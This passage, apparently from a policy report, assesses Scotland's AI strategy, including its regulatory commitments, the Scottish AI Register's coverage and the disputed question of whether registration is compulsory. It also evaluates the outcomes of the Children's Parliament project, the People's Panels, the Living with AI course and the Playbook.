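Mia is also an exception to the Joint Committee's complaint that UK law applies too late, because medical device law applies before sale. The complaint is more accurate for school software, since a council could buy the biased reading tool imagined earlier without any UK regulator having to approve it. Under the EU Act, software that evaluates pupils' learning is high-risk, so the supplier would have to check its data for bias before selling the tool, though in most cases it could assess its own compliance.

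### What the 2026 strategy asks for

In its 2026 strategy, the Scottish Government made three commitments on regulation, all due by 2027. It will press the UK Government to put the OECD principles on a statutory footing. It will review whether devolved areas need additional safeguards for particular sectors, and publish a report. It will also use that review to show closer alignment with the EU AI Act. It also wants to use "sandboxes", which are controlled trials of changes to regulation.

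One reason the Scottish Government gives is certainty. It argues that regulators across the UK already work to principles that match the OECD's, and that referring to the OECD in legislation or guidance would ensure they continue to match. The table mostly supports the first claim. But writing a principle into law gives certainty only if people can tell what it requires, and the OECD did not write its principles for that purpose. A regulator could hardly fine a company for breaching the principle that "AI should benefit people and the planet". The principle that people should be able to understand and challenge results is closer to a usable rule, but it does not specify who must explain what, how soon, or what happens if they refuse.

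Vague wording can still work in law. Data protection law requires organisations to use personal data "fairly", which is no more exact than the OECD principles, and the requirement works because there are also definitions, detailed duties, a regulator and decided cases. The OECD principles could therefore serve as the opening section of an AI Act, or as considerations that regulators must take into account, much as UK ministers proposed in 2023, but they could not be the whole Act. The Scottish Government has not specified which role it wants them to have. A statute would also have to specify whether it meant the OECD's 2019 text, the 2024 revision or a later version.

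Its other main reason is trade. The Scottish Government argues that when a voluntary system meets a statutory one, "the heavier burden of compliance" falls on firms from the voluntary side, which must prove their compliance to a foreign authority. This is only partly right, because a German company selling a high-risk system must prove its compliance too. Scottish suppliers of such systems do face an extra cost, because the Act requires suppliers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but a UK law would not remove that requirement. An agreement under which the EU accepted assessments carried out in Britain would help more. UK rules close to the EU's might make such an agreement easier to negotiate, but a UK law containing only the OECD principles would give exporters a second set of duties with little benefit when they sell to the EU.

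Alignment with the EU Act therefore suits the trade argument better than alignment with the OECD principles, and is closer to what the Joint Committee proposed. One reason for caution is that the EU is still changing its rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the Act's direct scope. Another is that Alex Sobel, the Joint Committee's chair, argued that nowhere in the world has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose", which presumably includes the EU.

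UK ministers are unwilling to commit to a bill, but the devolved review is the part of the plan that Scotland can carry out alone. A Scottish Act of 2021 already lets Scottish ministers copy EU law on devolved matters by regulation. The Scottish Parliament could also require councils to tell families when software has assessed a pupil or influenced a decision about care, provided the new duty did not encroach on data protection law. That would make the most practical of the 2021 principles an obligation. As of early December 2026, the Scottish Government does not appear to have announced that the review has begun or who will conduct it.

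## What was done to deliver it

The Scottish AI Alliance's main outputs were a public register of AI systems, a project with primary school pupils, two public panels, an online course and a guide for organisations. The Alliance and its partners supplied most of the evidence on how these went, and nearly all of it consists of counts of visits, downloads, learners and events. These counts show effort and some demand, but they cannot show whether any AI system in Scotland became fairer or safer, and there is very little evidence on that.

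### What the Scottish AI Register discloses

The register is the main test of whether Scotland has delivered "trustworthy" AI, because the Alliance said that AI must be transparent and disclosed. It began in 2021 as a challenge from CivTech, a Scottish Government programme that sets public-sector problems for companies to solve. The challenge was to give citizens "trust and agency" over the use of algorithms. The Finnish start-up Saidot won the work, and the register opened in March 2023.

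*Programme 8*, a Scottish AI Alliance progress report on the strategy's second year, says an entry covers the data a system uses, how the system works, who is accountable for it, how its owners assess its impact and manage its risks, and where people oversee it. Entries are meant to follow a system from first idea to retirement, and the public can ask questions and leave comments. This covers much more than the Alliance's short definition of "trustworthy". Measured accuracy is not on the list, though risk management might include it.

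Public bodies describe their own AI systems. The Scottish Government's instruction page, *Record your AI system*, tells officials to fill in a template, send it to the AI policy team and keep it up to date. It also tells them to check the register before developing a new system, in case another body already has a similar one.

The register opened with two entries. In one, the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which handles referrals of children who may need protection, was exploring whether AI could help to keep them safe. The other, involving the telephone health service NHS 24, aimed to make public services easier for disabled people to reach. Neil Hunter, the Administration's chief executive, later said that registering had brought it expert advice on ethics, rights and privacy. This is one of the few accounts of the register changing how a public body worked, although it comes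 from a government press release.

The Scottish Government's reply to a freedom of information request, *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*, reports that by 2024 the government had spent £236,989 on the design challenge and £97,320 on the contract to run and develop the site. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Impact Report* (2025) recorded 22 entries and 8,484 website visits. Dividing the combined spending by the number of entries gives a crude figure of about £15,000 each, though the money also paid for a private area where officials can find guidance on risk and policy.

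A year later, the Scottish AI Alliance's closing report, *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026), gave the totals as "20+" entries and "8,000+" visits. Either growth had nearly stopped or the Alliance had rounded down the old figures. No newer official total had come to light by early December 2026.

### Whether registration is compulsory

Official statements on this conflict:

- In March 2024, the Scottish Government's *Increasing AI transparency* announced that registration would become mandatory for any use of AI in the public sector, in phases, starting with government departments.
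- In July 2025, officials wrote that the register was "currently voluntary", though they expected public bodies to use it, and that councils had no duty to report their AI. This reply appears in the Scottish Government's *Local Authority digital systems and use of artificial intelligence queries* (2025).
- In December 2025, officials told another requester that ministers "have mandated use of the Register" and were still working to extend it. The Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026) contains that reply.
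- In March 2026, Lochhead (2026) told a committee of the Scottish Parliament that use of the register "remains mandated for the public sector".

The phased introduction of the requirement explains most of the conflict between the July 2025 reply and Lochhead's letter. In its closing report, the Scottish AI Alliance described the requirement as applying to the Scottish Government and its core agencies. Other bodies were not yet covered. The reply therefore understated the duty on the government and its core agencies, and the letter overstated the duty on other bodies.

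The Scottish Government attributed the slow spread to a shortage of resources and to the Verity House Agreement, a 2023 pact with councils based on the rule "local by default, national by agreement". Ministers say that under the agreement they cannot direct councils' everyday business. This fairly describes how ministers have chosen to deal with councils, but the agreement is political and would not stop the Scottish Parliament from passing a law. It also does not explain the slow spread among health boards, which answer to ministers, so a shortage of resources seems the more likely reason there.

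In the foreword to the closing report, Lochhead called Scotland the first country to mandate an AI register for the public sector. This overstated the requirement's scope, since at that point it applied only to the government and its core agencies. The Alliance itself had reported in 2023 that the Netherlands had a national register and planned to make it compulsory from 2025.

### What the register leaves out

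The register is incomplete even for central government. The Scottish Government said in December 2025 that the register covers systems still in development and AI that is "not being centrally delivered". This seems to leave out tools that the government supplies to everyone, such as Microsoft's assistant Copilot. In a reply published by the Scottish Government, Disclosure Scotland, which checks criminal records, reported having no AI systems in use, although its staff had access to Copilot.

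That exclusion is large. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) surveyed 130 public-sector staff in Scotland and found that 98 used AI tools their employer had approved, 94 of whom used Copilot. About a fifth of all respondents admitted to using personal, unapproved tools for work at least occasionally, and no register is likely to capture those. The sample is small and may well over-represent people with strong views on AI, but the register's 22 entries are very unlikely to describe how Scottish public servants use the technology.

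The government has struggled to describe its own use of AI. In October 2025 officials declined to list its AI systems or supply evaluations of them and procedures for handling bias. The Scottish Government (2026) said the information was scattered across departments and would cost more than the £600 legal limit to collect. Lochhead later told the committee that the register gave "the best overview" of AI use inside government, which is consistent with that explanation because nobody had a fuller list.

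Councils' use of AI provides another check on how complete the register is. *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025* (Blaha, Shorr and colleagues, 2025) scored 208 councils across the UK, mainly from published documents. Senior managers from only 26 councils answered its questionnaire. The STV News article *Scotland leading local government adoption of AI, report finds* gave the study's Scottish results: almost a third of councils were piloting or using AI, and more than a fifth used it in day-to-day work. If the first figure held for all 32 Scottish councils, about ten would have had at least one system each. Some of those systems would be missing from the register unless councils supplied nearly half of its entries. The gap is probably wider, because a study of published documents will miss councils that use AI without announcing it.

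The UK Government has its own scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the Scottish Government describes as complementary to its own register and mandatory since January 2025. It requires UK departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly, including some algorithms that are not AI. Unlike the UK scheme, the Scottish register covers back-office tools and systems still at the idea stage. The UK scheme's focus better suits someone who has lost a benefit because of an algorithm, while the Scottish register would be more useful to a campaigner trying to influence a system before launch. Neither is compulsory for Scottish councils, whose decisions on schools and social care are among those that families would most want to check.

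### The Children's Parliament project

The best evidence for "inclusive" is a three-year project by the charity Children's Parliament, the Alliance and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The project's final report, Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I*, describes work with 140 children aged 8 to 12. Most were in four classes, in Glasgow, Edinburgh, Stirling and Shetland, that took part for two years. Because whole classes took part, the participants were not limited to children already keen on technology. The report gives no reason for choosing those schools.

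The children first learned what AI was and what rights they had. This took longer than planned because the subject proved so complex. Each class then spent a day with an organisation that was working on AI, such as a health service team developing diagnostic tools, and another day with an artist. A group of 25 "Investigators" drew the results together, and in 2024 they turned them into twelve calls to action:

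- **Fairness and bias:** Adults should ask children for their views when designing or using AI. Many different people, including children, should help to develop it. Its use should not harm any of children's rights.
- **Safety and security:** Rules should limit the data that companies gather about children. Companies should not train AI on that data without asking the children. Children need more information that they can understand.
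- **AI in education:** Systems in schools should work for neurodivergent children. Teachers should get support in using AI, including to make learning fun. AI should not replace teachers.
- **Learning about AI:** AI should be in the curriculum. More children should understand what happens when they use it. Teachers should learn about AI and children's rights.

The official response was supportive but limited. Corine van der Schans, of the government's AI policy team, wrote that the government "fully supports the calls to action". The Alliance's closing report lists van der Schans as a member of its own team, so the endorsement came from within the partnership behind the project. Clare Hicks, the government's director for education reform, reported progress on one call, about the place of AI in the curriculum, through a review that was still under way. The government does not appear to have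 answered all twelve calls individually. The calls about companies' use of data would have been the hardest for it to meet, because data protection law is reserved to the UK Parliament.

The clearest changes were in education. Children's Parliament joined a working group on a curriculum framework for AI, and Judy Robertson of the University of Edinburgh credited the charity with putting children's rights "at the very centre of it". According to the charity, the children's work also led to a line in the government's guidelines for schools stating that AI should support and not replace "human-centred teaching".

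There is one hint that the children influenced an AI system. Edmond Ho, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, works on software that analyses videos of babies' movements to detect epileptic spasms. After a workshop with the Stirling class, Ho wrote that the children's concerns had "reinforced our initial ideas" about keeping a human in the loop. The children therefore strengthened a design idea the researchers already had. A more definite change is that colleagues in Glasgow also began recruiting children and parents to advise on medical research.

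The Alliance claimed that more than 120,000 children "have benefited" from the project's teaching pack. Children's Parliament counted 4,722 downloads of the pack's resources in its first six months. The Alliance's figure equals about 25 children per download, roughly one class, so it looks like an estimate of how many pupils might have seen the material. Children's Parliament wrote in January 2026 that it was too early to report lasting educational results.

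The charity also acknowledged that every workshop took place in a mainstream school, which left out children in special or residential schools, those taught at home and those who rarely attend. Although the project was the agenda's most successful piece of participation, it did not achieve its aim of giving children a permanent way to influence AI policy. "Sustained and embedded mechanisms eluded us," the charity wrote. The project's partners spent the last phase on teaching materials instead.

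### The People's Panels and Living with AI

The Alliance ran two People's Panels for adults in 2025, one on AI and climate with the Glasgow School of Art, and one on health and care with a government directorate. A Community Advisory Group helped guide them. At the one-day climate panel, participants weighed trade-offs using exhibits that students had designed. One of their main recommendations was to consider AI's effects on the climate as a whole system.

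The Alliance called the participants "diverse", but its closing report did not explain how it had chosen them. A panel can speak for the public only if its members resemble the public, which is why citizens' assemblies usually pick people by lot. Without that explanation, the panels are better evidence of what interested people think after a day's discussion than of Scottish opinion.

The Alliance reported that the panels' ideas "fed directly into policy conversations". The government's chief data officer, Tom Wilkinson, went further, writing that the panels and the work with children had "directly influenced policy". Neither named a decision that a panel had changed. The climate panel's most definite results were a short online course and a set of web resources, both produced by the Alliance.

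Living with AI, a free online course for people with no technical background, began in September 2023 and relaunched in March 2025. The Scottish AI Alliance reported more than 1,500 individual learners and a completion rate of 34%, compared with an industry average of about 13%. If that rate applies to all 1,500, about 500 people finished the course, out of a Scottish population of about 5.5 million.

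The closing report added that more than 17,000 people had access to the course through 17 partner organisations, including colleges and the Scottish Government, but this means only that their employer or college hosted it. The Alliance did not report how many of them opened the course, or whether those who finished it became better at spotting misleading claims about AI.

It did ask people at two of its regional conferences whether they felt more certain about AI and its impact on society, and 60% in Dundee and 50% in Glasgow said yes. This is a rare measure of effect rather than attendance, but people can feel more certain without being better informed.

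### The Playbook and the missing charter

Guidance for organisations is the nearest test of "ethical", because it would have to turn the national values into instructions. The 2021 strategy promised a Scottish AI Playbook, which the Alliance launched in October 2024 after several versions, more than halfway through the strategy's life. The Alliance had first imagined the Playbook as a starting point for anyone curious about AI, then narrowed its audience to organisations in the early stages of using AI.

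The Playbook includes a main guide, a glossary, case studies, a six-stage scale for judging how far an organisation has got with AI, and 23 resources from other bodies. There is also material on procurement and governance, and a five-part course on children's rights. One piece of the Alliance's advice to businesses had real ethical content, namely that deciding against AI could be "a perfectly valid business decision".

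By spring 2025 organisations had downloaded the main guide 642 times, and the website later passed 15,000 visits. The Alliance also named users, including the NHS Knowledge Network, which used the Playbook as guidance for implementing AI. No organisation had to use the Playbook, and nobody appears to have checked whether those that did went on to test for bias, drop an unsuitable tool or write better contracts.

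The planned public sector charter might have placed more obligations on public bodies. The 2021 strategy included a commitment to reach agreement on developing one, with a way for the public to give feedback. *Programme 8* lists this as action 3.7 but reports no progress on it, and the Alliance's closing report does not mention a charter. The government does not appear to have published one or announced that it had dropped the idea. The register's online comment box may have taken over part of the charter's purpose, but it does not commit public bodies to anything.

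Other work now addresses some of the same issues. The ethical framework that Lochhead offered the committee was due by 2026, and the government was also developing procurement rules for responsible AI. Councils are further behind. Moray Council's *FOI Request* (2026) records that in February the council was still working on a Scotland-wide AI policy with the Digital Office, the councils' shared technology body. O'Sullivan's *Embedding ethical and responsible AI part of new 'action plan'* (2026) reported in October that the Digital Office had made responsible and ethical AI a priority for 2026 to 2028.

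Written rules may not be enough to stop staff using unapproved AI tools. In O'Sullivan's survey of public servants, almost one in five of those who called their employer's AI rules clear still used such tools. One respondent in education said that policy forbade anything unapproved but "everyone does stuff that hasn't been approved".

### The case for starting with literacy

The Alliance put so much effort into courses and conversations because it believed that the people AI affects should help to shape decisions about it. It argued that most of them did not feel equipped to join in and needed to learn about AI first. The *Impact Report* states that AI's development "must be a democratic movement, not a purely technological one". The Alliance also expected an informed population to produce stronger businesses.

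The children's project supports this argument. The pupils needed months of learning before they could make specific demands, some of which then reached official guidance. In a consultation in the first week, they would probably have raised little more than worries about robots.

But organisations can be given duties before the public learns about AI. A health board can test a system on different groups of patients before they take a course. General knowledge of AI is also of limited use without facts about particular systems. A parent who had completed Living with AI might know to ask whether software had scored their child's reading, but would probably not find the answer on the register, because the council has no duty to put it there. The Alliance partly acknowledged this problem when it wrote that its work helped people to influence decisions "when there's political will to make that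 possible".

The Alliance's 2024 review suggested an AI Trust Index, which could have shown whether any of this was working. A yearly survey would have cost little compared with the register. Nobody appears to have built the index, and the closing report does not mention it. The nearest substitute is the average trust score of 4.5 out of 10 in O'Sullivan's survey, but that survey covered only 130 public servants, and there is no earlier score for comparison.
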